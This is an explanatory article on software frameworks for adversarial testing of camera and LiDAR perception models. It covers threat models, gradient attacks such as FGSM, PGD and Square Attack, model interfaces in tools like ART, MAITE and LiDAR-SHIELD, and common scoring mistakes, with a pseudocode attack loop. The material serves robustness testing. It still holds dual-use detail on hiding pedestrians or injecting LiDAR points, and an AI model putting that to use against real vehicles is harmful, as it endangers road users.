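# Reusable adversarial testing frameworks for deep-learning perception models

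## What is a reusable adversarial testing framework for perception models?

A reusable adversarial testing framework is a software system that searches for inputs on which a perception model fails. A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as a camera image or a laser scan, into labels, boxes or a map of the scene. The framework alters the sensor data, runs the model on the result and measures how much worse the model performs. It is reusable if the same attacks and scores work on many models, so that engineers can connect a new model without rebuilding the rest.

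Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a research organisation in San Antonio, Texas, worked on this problem from April 2018 to April 2019. According to SwRI, developers had adopted deep learning so fast that many never fully considered the security implications, and the algorithms were already in safety-critical applications. Researchers had already found attacks, though some worked only in simulation. SwRI wanted a testing framework that would start from these attacks, produce new ones that work in the physical world, and "easily adapt to a wide variety of deep learning algorithms". By the end of the project, it had a framework that tested for wrong labels and wrong positions, and a better way of making printed patterns work at an angle to the camera.

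In its announcement, SwRI (2019) gave the hypothetical example of a stopped bus with a deceptive pattern on its back that looks like an advertisement. The collision-avoidance system in the car behind might mistake the bus for a harmless shopping bag, and the car would keep moving. In everyday use, the framework ran the same attacks repeatedly against a variety of detectors, which engineers need to do to find out whether a fix works.

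A framework that has to run on every model, though, can take little advantage of the quirks of any one, while a real attacker may have spent months on a single model. The main doubt about the framework's results is how many weaknesses it misses for that reason.

### What the models take in and put out

For example, a tester might have to check two models before a vehicle goes on the road. One finds pedestrians in camera images, and the other finds vehicles using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

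A camera image reaches a network as an array of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. In classification, the simplest perception task, the network computes a score for each class from the whole array, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The pedestrian model does a harder task, object detection, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The network produces many more candidate boxes than the final list contains, and a later step normally discards the weak and duplicate ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, 845 in all. Several candidates may cover the same pedestrian, so an attacker who wants to hide that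 person has to suppress all of them.

A LiDAR scan is a point cloud, a list of the three-dimensional positions where the laser hit something. The vehicle model takes in this list and outputs three-dimensional boxes. Another common task, segmentation, labels every pixel or point as, for example, road, building or car. Many LiDAR segmentation networks work on a flattened version of the scan, with one row for each laser beam and one column for each horizontal direction. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026), which describes a testing framework for LiDAR models, uses flattened scans of 64 by 1,024 values from one dataset and 40 by 1,800 from another. It attacks the flattened scan to test segmentation and the raw points to test detection, so even within LiDAR, a single attack does not suit every model.

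### Loss, gradient and adversarial example

A loss function condenses a model's error on one input into a single number. For a detector, as Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, set out, the loss usually has a term for the class, a term for the position of the box and a term for whether the box contains an object at all. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

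$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, \theta, y)$$

Here x is the input, θ the parameters, y the correct answer and δ the change the attacker makes. Δ is the set of changes the test allows. The most common rule for images is that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget.

The input gradient tells the attacker which way to push. It has one entry for each value in the input, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. For a small change ρ, the paper on an early attack library, *Foolbox* (2017), gives the approximation

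$$L(x+\rho, y) \approx L(x, y) + \rho^{\top}\nabla_x L(x, y)$$

The quickest way to use up the budget is therefore to raise every pixel value whose entry is positive and lower every one whose entry is negative, each by the full ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called this the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used it to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a picture, with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

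Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change is enough. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the aimed change shifts the output by ε × m × n. Each input changes only slightly, but n is large. Even the 52 by 52 colour image above has 8,112 values. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out, so its typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For that image, the aimed change has about 90 times the effect of random noise if the weights are all of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, and took the success of such a crude attack as evidence.

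An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration can be plainly visible. An adversarial patch, for example, is a pattern, often printed, that causes errors wherever it appears in the scene.

### The threat model

Before attacking either model, the tester needs a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible or trivial to refute.

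For the pedestrian detector, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) provides a threat model that the tester could use almost unchanged. The attacker wears a patch to avoid detection by a surveillance system. They know everything about one detector while designing the patch, and they expect it to work on detectors they have never examined. They can't control the viewing angle, the distance or their position in the frame. Such conditions make a large difference. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against pedestrian detectors on roadside and similar infrastructure, the detector found people without a patch every time. With the study's own patch, it found a standing person 8.73% of the time and a walking person 35.63% of the time.

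In *ATLAS*, Mellon (2026) models a LiDAR attacker who has no access to the network but can interfere with the sensor to inject false points or remove real ones. The goal might be to make a real car vanish or a phantom car appear. Gkillas and colleagues also test an attacker who can shift every point by up to 5, 7 or 10 centimetres, so the attack budget is measured in distance rather than brightness. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that success rates from different threat models or goals are not directly comparable. If the tester's attacks succeed 60% of the time on the pedestrian detector and 30% on the vehicle detector, it does not follow that the vehicle detector is safer.

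Adversarial tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, while in a black-box test they have only its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds grey-box for the cases between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. It calls the white-box assumptions very strong, and justifies them as a way to test against the worst case.

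The white-box attacks in a framework can be weaker than its black-box attacks. The best possible white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best black-box one, because an attacker with gradients can also do everything an attacker without them can, but a framework may not include it. Gkillas and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same LiDAR segmentation model with the same data and budget. They measured mean intersection over union (IoU), which is how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. It fell from 64.7 to 38.3 under the gradient attack and to 19.5 under the attack that used only the model's outputs, so the white-box result was far from the worst case.

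### Library, benchmark and framework

An attack library, such as Foolbox, is a collection of attack code that saves testers from writing the attacks themselves. But Gkillas and colleagues complain that general-purpose libraries require testers to install the model in the library's software environment, adapt it to the library's conventions and resolve the resulting conflicts. They add that none of the libraries they reviewed natively supports LiDAR point clouds. They had a reason to emphasize these problems, because they were presenting their own alternative.

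A benchmark fixes the models, data and scores so that results are comparable. Winter and colleagues built one for object detectors because published attacks used different datasets and definitions of success, so nobody could tell which attack was better. A benchmark helps a researcher evaluate a new attack, but it is less useful to a tester whose pedestrian detector is probably not among its models. The distinction between a benchmark and a reusable framework is not sharp, since Mellon released the code that generates the *ATLAS* attacks, and others can extend it.

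A framework may contain a library and may be used to run a benchmark, but it also provides the machinery for connecting models its builders did not anticipate. In the pedestrian test, a data adapter, a small piece of code specific to the dataset, reads the images and the annotations that mark where the pedestrians are, and passes them on in a common format. A model adapter loads the detector, prepares each image as the detector requires, and returns the boxes and, for a white-box test, the gradient. The attack engine sits between the two adapters. It obtains the detector's output on the clean image, then repeatedly changes the image and obtains the new output until it reaches its limit on steps or queries. Scoring code then compares the clean and attacked outputs with the annotations, and a run record stores what another person would need to repeat the test.

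To test the LiDAR vehicle detector next, the tester writes two new adapters. The design by Gkillas and colleagues is meant to require nothing else, because the engine already contains attacks for each task it supports. A framework built only for cameras would take more work to reuse, since a point cloud has no pixels to brighten and its bounding boxes have a third dimension to score.

Results can depend on details in the run record, such as software versions. Ladner and colleagues fixed the exact version of the software that checks failures in their competition, because an input very close to a model's decision boundary may count as a failure on one installation and not on another. The record should include both the attack's settings and the measured size of the change to the input, because an attack can exceed its settings. Winter and colleagues found that one published attack, with its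 ε set to 5, changed pixels by as much as 7.

### Neighbouring kinds of test, and a different threat

Fog, rain and a dirty lens also make perception models fail, and testers have separate suites to measure how models cope with such natural disturbances. An adversarial test looks for the worst case, which random trials can easily miss. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A directed search might find one quickly, but it would not show how often a model will fail in fog, so one kind of test cannot replace the other.

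Formal verification proves mathematically that a model behaves correctly on every input in a stated region. A test covers one specific input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes, so an adversarial example may still exist even if all the tester's attacks fail. A proof would rule that out, but it can require too much computation. In *NNV3*, which describes a verification tool, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write that exact analysis can become intractable for large networks, and for large segmentation models they use sampling and a probabilistic guarantee instead. The 52 by 52 pixel detector is so small because its designers wanted to simplify verification. Even for small image classifiers trained to be provably robust, Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts hit a limit of 1,000 seconds.

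All the attacks so far change what a finished model receives while it is running. An attacker with access to the training data can instead tamper with that data, which Vassilev and colleagues class as poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory planted a backdoor in a common object detector during training, and separately studied patch attacks on running models. A backdoored model can work normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the scene. A framework that searches for damaging inputs won't necessarily find that trigger, so checking for it requires other methods, including control over where the training data came from.

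## What must the framework be able to ask of a model?

A framework is easier to reuse if it needs little from each model, because every extra requirement adds code to every model adapter. But an attack can only use what the adapter provides. The smallest interface that supports the main kinds of attack provides a description of the model's input and output, the model's predictions, and the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input.

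### Metadata, predictions and gradients

The framework first needs metadata, such as the shape of the input array, the range of permitted values and the task, so that it can build an input the model will accept. With metadata alone, it could add random noise to an image or paste in a patch made for another model, but it couldn't find out whether the change had worked.

If the framework can obtain a model's predictions, it can measure how much an attack degrades them and search for more damaging inputs. Square Attack, one of the black-box attacks that Gkillas and colleagues include, changes random square regions of the input and keeps the changes that strengthen the attack. LiDAttack, the black-box attack they include for detectors, uses a genetic algorithm to place 20 false points within half a metre of an object's box, and runs the model at most 1,000 times per object. Some attacks need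 the model's scores as well as its labels. Square Attack uses the scores to tell whether it is making progress, while HopSkipJump, another black-box attack, needs only the final label.

In principle, predictions are enough to estimate a gradient as well. The framework can change one input value by a small amount h and see how a loss computed from the scores responds:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

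Here e_i is an array with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. An 800 by 800 colour image has 1,920,000 values, so a single gradient would take 1,920,001 runs of the model. Backpropagation, the method that training uses, gives the exact gradient with only a few times the computation of one run. Estimators that try random directions need fewer runs than changing each value in turn, but their estimates are noisy. RBC Borealis added some to its library AdverTorch so that the library could attack models built in any software. The interface should therefore provide the gradient as a separate operation, even though this adds the most work to the adapter.

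The adapter also has to supply the loss. A detector's final list of boxes leaves out the candidates it discarded, so the framework can't reconstruct the training loss from that list. The choice of loss also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian needs the term for whether a box contains an object, and gains nothing by shifting the box slightly. If the adapter returns only the gradient of the summed loss, the attack may use part of its budget on errors the attacker doesn't want.

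An attacker who studies one network can use more specialized attacks, such as targeting the values inside a particular layer. A three-part interface removes the access these attacks need, and the three designs below differ in how easily a tester can restore it.

### Putting the model inside the attack library

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source attack library that IBM started and the LF AI & Data Foundation now maintains. To test a model with ART, an engineer wraps it in an object called an estimator. According to ART's *art.estimators* page, every estimator has a prediction method and properties for the input shape and the permitted range of values. A separate class adds a method that returns the gradient of the loss. Each attack has a list of requirements, and ART's *art.attacks* page documents a function that checks whether the estimator meets them. Before the test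 starts, this check can catch an attempt to run a gradient attack on a model without gradients.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) lets a tester choose which parts of an object detector's loss to attack, using a setting documented on its *art.estimators.object_detection* page. The tester can keep the objectness term and drop the box term, which solves the problem of the hidden pedestrian. ART can also return the activations of a chosen layer. The best argument for running the model and the attack in one process is that a tester who wants to study the model closely can access all of it.

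Sharing a process is also fast, since no data has to cross a network. ART's general interface still requires some copying, because it uses NumPy arrays, which sit in main memory, while the model usually runs on a graphics processor. ART's version of projected gradient descent (PGD) for PyTorch, the software in which most current perception models are built, avoids much of this copying. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, correcting the input after each step to keep it within the budget.

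The main drawback is that the library must support the software the model was built with. NewReleases' copy of the *ART 1.20.0* release notes shows that this version added support for version 8 and later of the YOLO detector, and removed support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, two older systems for building neural networks. A team with an old TensorFlow 1 classifier and a new YOLO detector therefore can't use the built-in wrappers for both in a single version of ART.

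Testers also often have to deal with differences between models even after a library puts them behind a common interface. ART once had separate classes for YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors. Version 1.18.0 replaced them with one class for all PyTorch detectors, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0* page. But its default loss names come from Faster R-CNN, so a tester who connects a detector with different loss terms has to know their names.

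The latest version of ART listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from July 2025. The page counts 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones, so ART is still widely used even if releases have slowed. In May 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) recorded a security flaw in versions up to 1.20.1. When the component that connects ART to the pipeline software Kubeflow loads a malicious model file, it can run a program hidden inside. The flaw isn't in the estimator classes, but it illustrates a risk of the whole design, because a model file from a stranger may contain executable code and the tester opens it in the same process as everything else.

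Foolbox has a similar design but separates its parts more cleanly. The model, the success criterion and the distance measure are separate objects, so a tester can change one without changing the others. Version 3, a rewrite from 2020, runs directly on PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX arrays without converting them to NumPy. However, Foolbox was built around classifiers, and its standard success criteria don't fit detectors. It remains in use partly as a component of newer tools. PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* page, for example, lists it as an optional plug-in for a PyTorch attack library.

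CleverHans, from 2016, is mainly of historical interest. Its early versions added the attack to the model's TensorFlow graph, the network's list of operations. This made gradients easy to obtain but tied the attacks to TensorFlow. Version 4, in 2021, also supported PyTorch and JAX.

### Agreeing on data types

The second design leaves the tools as they are and standardises what passes between them. MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a library from MIT, defines five kinds of component: models, datasets, data loaders, augmentations and metrics. MIT's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) specifies each as a protocol, which in Python is a list of the methods and attributes an object must have. Any object that has them qualifies, even if it doesn't inherit from a MAITE class.

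To comply, a model only has to accept a batch of inputs, return a batch of predictions, and have metadata with at least an identifier. Images are arrays with the colour channel first. A detector returns boxes, labels and scores for each image. An augmentation takes a batch of images, annotations and metadata and returns a modified batch. It can record its changes in the metadata, such as the angle by which it rotated an image. A metric collects predictions and correct answers, then computes a score. Because these parts are compatible, one evaluation function can run any compliant model on any compliant dataset for the same task.

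The design suits an organisation that wants to combine tools from several suppliers. NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, simulates realistic image disturbances, and its *JATIC Interoperability* page lists adapters that turn these into MAITE augmentations for classification and detection. IBM's HEART library, part of a US defence testing programme, adapts a selection of ART's attacks in the same way. A tester can therefore measure a detector on clean images, with simulated blur, and under attack, changing only the augmentation.

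Unlike blur, an attack needs the model as well as the image, and MAITE's model protocol has no method for a loss or a gradient. MIT's example of a compliant model is a classifier written in NumPy, which can't compute gradients automatically. HEART gets its gradients through ART instead. IBM's *heart_library.estimators.object_detection package* page shows that HEART's detector extends ART's detector class and adds MAITE's conventions. So a model that only complies with MAITE is ready for black-box attacks, but the tester must wrap it a second time for a white-box attack.

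The evaluation function takes the model and the attack as separate arguments, and the attack has its own reference to a model. If the two models differ, the test measures transfer, which is the success of an attack on a model it wasn't made for. The tester may want this, but if the mismatch is accidental, the score will probably be too favourable.

MAITE's core depends only on NumPy and one small typing package, according to MIT's *Welcome to MAITE's documentation!* page. It is also fast, because tools that use the same kind of array can exchange data without converting it. But the model and the testing tools normally run in one Python environment, so MAITE doesn't remove conflicts between their other dependencies. A team that uses HEART also has to install ART.

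The shared agreement can change. According to the HEART changelog reproduced on Safety's *Heart-library* page, version 0.5.0 added metadata to HEART's estimators, augmentations, metrics and datasets to match MAITE 0.7.0. An earlier release had reworked the inputs for MAITE 0.6.0. HEART has since reached 0.7.0, according to IBM. MAITE's classification and detection protocols are for images, so everyone would have to agree on a new set of types before they could exchange LiDAR detectors in this way.

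### Leaving the model in its own container

LiDAR-SHIELD, a framework by Gkillas and colleagues, keeps the model and the attack code apart by running the dataset reader, the attack engine and the model in separate Docker containers. The attack engine sends the model requests over HTTP. The /info endpoint returns metadata, /forward returns predictions and /gradient returns the input gradient.

To connect a model, the engineer writes one function, load_model(device), which returns the network, the loss, the metadata and the device the network runs on. The engine requests the metadata once per session. After that, a black-box attack uses only /forward, and a white-box attack also uses /gradient.

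This design is most useful for old research code. A LiDAR detector from several years ago may run only with particular versions of PyTorch and the graphics drivers, and a container lets it keep them while the attack engine uses current ones. The separation could also let a company keep its model on its own machines and give an outside tester access only to /forward, which would guarantee that the test was black-box. A malicious model file would do less harm in a container, although a container isn't a perfect barrier.

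The framework by Gkillas and colleagues saves users the work of moving a model into another environment, but somebody who understands the model still has to write load_model. That is glue code, so the paper overstates when it says the framework needs no model-specific glue code.

They don't report how long the tests take, but their settings give an idea of the traffic. PGD with 40 steps needs 40 gradient requests per scan and two predictions, one before the attack and one after. Square Attack needs about 1,000 predictions. If each request added five milliseconds of delay, 1,000 scans would take an extra 3.5 minutes with PGD and 83 minutes with Square Attack. An 800 by 800 colour image takes up 7.7 megabytes at four bytes per value, so a camera detector with the same arrangement would move about 614 megabytes per image over 40 steps, including the returned gradients. That is tolerable on a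 single machine, but over an office network the transfer could take longer than running the model.

The more serious drawback is that the engine has limited control over the model. It can't inspect a layer inside the network or switch off a part that behaves randomly. It gets the gradient of the loss the engineer put in load_model, so a test with a different goal may need a different loader. A tester who controls the container can add what is missing, but then the contract is no longer the same for every model.

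### Connecting a camera detector and PointPillars

The sketch below connects two models to one attack: a Faster R-CNN that finds pedestrians in camera images, and PointPillars, a LiDAR detector that divides the ground into a grid of vertical columns and summarises the points in each. The function names follow LiDAR-SHIELD, which attacks only LiDAR models and so would need the image rule added.

```
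# CHANGES FOR EVERY MODEL
load_model(device):                     # camera detector
    model     = Faster R-CNN with trained weights
    criterion = class + box + objectness losses
    info      = input: 3 x H x W, values 0 to 1
                boxes: x1, y1, x2, y2 in pixels
    return model, criterion, info, device

load_model(device):                     # PointPillars
    model     = PointPillars with trained weights
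    criterion = class + 3D box + direction losses
    info      = input: N x 4 (x, y, z, reflectance)
                boxes: centre, size, heading in metres
    return model, criterion, info, device

# CHANGES FOR EVERY KIND OF DATA
image_rule: step each pixel by the sign of its gradient;
            keep it within eps of the original and in 0 to 1
point_rule: move each point along its gradient;
            keep it within eps metres of where it started

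# NEVER CHANGES
attack(service, x0, y, rule, steps):
    clean = service.forward(x0)
    x = x0
    repeat steps times:
        g = service.gradient(x, y)
        x = rule(x, g, x0)
    return clean, service.forward(x), x
```

A second camera detector would need only a new loader. The first LiDAR model would also need a rule for points, a data adapter that reads scans, and a score for three-dimensional boxes, all of which later LiDAR detectors could share.

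The shared part is short, and much of the difficulty is in the two rules. For example, each LiDAR point has three spatial coordinates and a fourth value for the strength of the reflection. If a rule treated all four values alike, a perturbation budget of 0.1 metres would also let the reflectance change by 0.1, on a scale that often runs from 0 to 1. The program would then test an unintended threat model without raising an error.

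### Mistakes that produce no error message

#### Colour scaling

Some software stores brightness from 0 to 255, and some from 0 to 1. IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent* guide tells users to specify the range that matches their data. If they don't, a perturbation limit (ε) of 8 meant for the 0-to-255 scale allows any change on the 0-to-1 scale, and an ε of 0.03 meant for the 0-to-1 scale allows changes so small on the 0-to-255 scale that rounding to whole numbers erases them.

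Many networks also expect normalised colours, so the software subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. In the example on IBM's detector page, these are 0.485 and 0.229 for red, and the wrapper applies them, so the attack works on ordinary pixel values. If the tester normalises the images beforehand instead, an ε of 0.03 corresponds to only 0.03 × 0.229, or about 0.007, in real brightness. The attack then has less than a quarter of its intended strength, and the model looks robust. If the framework also clips the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1, every red value below 0.485 rises to 0.485. This damages the picture before the attack begins, and the tester wrongly attributes the effect to the attack.

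Normalising an image twice is also an easy mistake. PyTorch's Faster R-CNN takes inputs from 0 to 1 and normalises them itself. In *Questions about Mask RCNN*, a PyTorch forum user working with the closely related Mask R-CNN asked whether to transform the images first or pass the means and standard deviations to the model. Doing both turns a mid-grey value of 0.5 into 0.07 and then −1.83. Black normally becomes −2.12, so the network receives mid-grey as nearly black.

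#### Resizing

IBM's example scales the shorter side of each image to 800 pixels and keeps only the central 800 by 800 square. A 1,920 by 1,080 camera image becomes 1,422 pixels wide, and the crop removes 311 pixels from each side. A pedestrian near the left edge whose right side is at pixel 400 in the original would end at pixel 296 after scaling, so the crop would remove them entirely. If the annotations still include this person, the evaluation will count a missed detection for someone who isn't in the image.

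The tester also has to decide whether the attack comes before or after resizing. An attack on the resized image assumes that the attacker can change data inside the vehicle's computer. If the tester attacks the original image instead, the gradient has to pass through the resizing step, and shrinking the image averages out some of the perturbation's fine detail. These are different threat models, and the tester should note in the run record which one they used.

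#### Box formats

MAITE and ART list the horizontal coordinate of each box corner first, while IBM's page for the HEART detector lists the vertical coordinate first. The page may be wrong, since the HEART class is built on ART's. If a box were read in the wrong order, a pedestrian at pixels 400 to 440 across and 200 to 320 down would become a short, wide object that doesn't overlap the original box. A type checker wouldn't detect the swap, because both versions are arrays of four numbers.

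Three-dimensional boxes can be misplaced if the dataset and the detector define position differently. The driving dataset KITTI records a car's position at the bottom of its box, while many detectors use the centre. For a car 1.5 metres high, confusing the two shifts the box vertically by 0.75 metres. The shifted box still matches the correct one when seen from above, but their three-dimensional overlap (intersection over union) is only about 0.33, and KITTI requires 0.7 to count a car as detected.

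A tester can catch most scoring mistakes by checking that the model reaches its published accuracy on clean data. This check misses a box error that affects only the gradient, because the clean score is still correct. The attack then pushes the detector away from a box in the wrong place, so the attack fails and the model appears stronger than it is.

#### Training and inference modes

According to PyTorch's *fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn* page, the detector returns its losses in training mode and its predictions in inference mode. A white-box attack needs both outputs, so the adapter has to keep switching modes. But training mode also turns on behaviour meant only for training. In *Get losses during validation torchvision FasterRCNN model*, a PyTorch user reported that the validation loss for the same sample was different on every run. One reason is that this detector computes its loss on a random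 selection of candidate boxes. Some networks also use dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

Batch normalisation can have a more lasting effect. It rescales values inside the network, and in training mode a standard PyTorch batch normalisation layer updates its stored averages every time the model runs, even if nobody is training it. PointPillars uses batch normalisation, so 40 attack steps in the wrong mode could slightly alter the model and affect all later results, including those on clean scans. ART has separate switches that keep dropout and batch normalisation in inference mode while the rest of the detector computes its losses. An HTTP engine has no such switch and relies on whoever wrote the loader to set the modes correctly. It can at least run the same clean scan before and after an attack and check that the predictions agree.

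#### Steps with no useful gradient

IBM's guide states that PGD needs a fully differentiable model, but most detectors contain steps that aren't differentiable. One is non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score, discards any that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change these decisions, so their gradient is zero, and the discarded boxes contribute nothing. If the attack uses only the final list, it may suppress the one visible box around a pedestrian, only for the next candidate to replace it. The usual solution is to compute the loss on all the candidates before this step and use the final list only for scoring.

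LiDAR detectors have a similar problem at the other end of the network. Many begin with voxelisation, which assigns each point to a cell in a grid. In PointPillars the cells are normally columns 16 centimetres wide. A gradient can show how the output changes as a point moves within its column, but not what happens when the point crosses into the next one. If points are evenly spread within the columns, a sideways shift of 5 centimetres moves about 31% of them into a neighbouring column, and 10 centimetres moves about 63%. Some implementations do the voxelisation outside PyTorch, so no gradient reaches the raw points unless the engineer adds code for it. Gkillas and colleagues attack raw points through /gradient but don't explain how their service handles voxelisation.

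A tester can check any gradient g against the loss itself. For a direction d and a small distance h, the two sides of this formula should nearly agree:

$$\frac{L(x+hd) - L(x-hd)}{2h} \approx g^{\top}d$$

The check needs the value of the loss, which ART provides but the three LiDAR-SHIELD addresses don't, so returning the loss along with the gradient would be worthwhile. For PointPillars, the tester should try several distances. At a tenth of a millimetre, hardly any points change column, and a correct implementation will pass. If the two sides disagree at 5 or 10 centimetres, the gradient is a poor guide to changes as large as the attack allows. Either the grid or curvature in the network can cause this disagreement, and in both cases a failed attack would be weak evidence that the detector is robust.

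## How can one attack be written once and run on many kinds of model?

The attack loop above ran on both Faster R-CNN and PointPillars because everything specific to the model or the data sat outside it. Most attacks can be split into four parts in a similar way. The objective is a number that measures how close the attacker is to the goal. The allowed changes limit what the attacker may do to the input, the search method looks for the allowed change with the best objective, and the stopping rule sets when the search ends. Moving to a new task mainly affects the objective and the allowed changes, so a framework can usually keep the search method and the stopping rule.

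### Attacks as combinations of parts

Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019), in *The Attack Generator*, set out most of this division. They complained that researchers published attacks one at a time, each for a fixed threat model, and that the main attack libraries offered only small collections. In their description, an attack is an optimisation problem together with a method for solving it. A typical problem is

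$$\min_{\delta \in A}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l\big(F(x_i+\delta),\, y_i^{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

Here F is the model, the x's are N images, δ is the change, A is the set of changes the attacker can make, and l is the loss measured against the output the attacker wants. If N is 1, the attack looks for a change that works on a single image. If N is large, it looks for one change that works on all the images. The search can be the same in both cases.

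Assion and colleagues demonstrated the idea by modifying an existing attack that removes pedestrians from a segmentation network's output. They changed only the target output to create an attack that enlarges pedestrians, which could mislead a vehicle about their distance. They also replaced the pixel noise with a flow field, which shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, and again removed the pedestrians. They illustrated both attacks on a single image and gave no success rates, so the experiment shows that recombined attacks can work but provides little evidence of their strength.

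Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested recombination on a larger scale. They broke eight well-known attacks into four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three measures of the size of the change, four optimisers and two optional steps. These make 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 combinations, of which 568 were new. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, some of the new attacks pushed accuracy below 1% with smaller changes than any of the known attacks needed. The changes were 41% smaller when measured by the number of pixels changed, 50% smaller by Euclidean size, and 8% smaller by the largest change to any pixel.

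Some combinations of parts worked badly. For example, a random starting point changes nearly every pixel, so it immediately uses up most of a budget that limits the number of changed pixels. A framework therefore needs to record which parts work well together, as well as which parts it has.

Sheatsley and colleagues attacked only classifiers, with full access to each model, and their three image datasets all contain very small pictures. There is less evidence for detectors. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends a camouflage attack from object detectors to segmentation networks by replacing the detection loss with a segmentation loss and leaving the rest unchanged. The resulting camouflage still fooled the detectors, and it sharply reduced the overlap between the predicted and true target regions in segmentation.

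Some software is now built the same way. Intel Labs' *Modular Adversarial Robustness Toolkit* builds attacks from interchangeable parts, including PyTorch's ordinary optimisers, and *SecML-Torch* lets users swap losses, optimisers and perturbation models.

The stopping rule has received less attention, but it affects both the running time and the result. An attack that stops at its first success saves time but leaves the input only just across the decision boundary, where rounding the pixel values might undo the attack. If the attack uses all its steps, the tester learns how far the model can go wrong. In segmentation, one wrong pixel among thousands is rarely the attacker's goal, so the tester has to set a threshold for success, such as mislabelling half of a pedestrian's pixels.

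### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

PGD, the repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, is the most common search method when gradients are available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, α is the step size, and Π is projection, which moves the result to the nearest allowed input. If the only limits are on individual pixel values, projection clips each value to its permitted range.

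Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack may change each value by at most 0.03, and the step size is 0.01. After a few steps, three of the pixel values are as follows.

| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.525 | +0.80 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| 0.200 | 0.180 | −0.02 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.990 | 0.995 | +0.30 | 1.005 | 1.000 |

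The first value exceeds its budget, so projection brings it back to 0.530. The second is exactly at its limit. The third is within its budget but above the maximum pixel value, so it is brought back to 1. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the second value moves as far as the first even though its gradient is 40 times smaller.

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so testers often run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached similar final losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. In the MNIST experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues, however, PGD needed a budget of 0.29 to push accuracy below 1%, while the best combination needed 0.22. The results aren't directly comparable, because Mądry and colleagues fixed the budget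 and compared losses, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that PGD has found the worst case.

The step size matters too. In their segmentation tests, Gkillas and colleagues started PGD from the clean scan and took 40 steps, each one-fortieth of the perturbation budget. A value could change by the full budget only if its gradient kept the same sign in all 40 steps. This may partly explain why PGD was so much weaker than Square Attack, which uses nearly the whole budget from the start.

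### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a search that needs only the model's scores. For a classifier, it tries to reduce the margin

$$L = f_y(\hat{x}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat{x})$$

which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin turns negative when the classifier makes a mistake, and the attack stops there.

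The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers a colour channel by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, adds either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square. After clipping, almost every value is again exactly ε above or below the original. For instance, if the original value is 0.50, the current one is 0.47 and ε is 0.03, adding 0.06 gives 0.53. The attack runs the model on the new image and keeps the change only if the margin has fallen.

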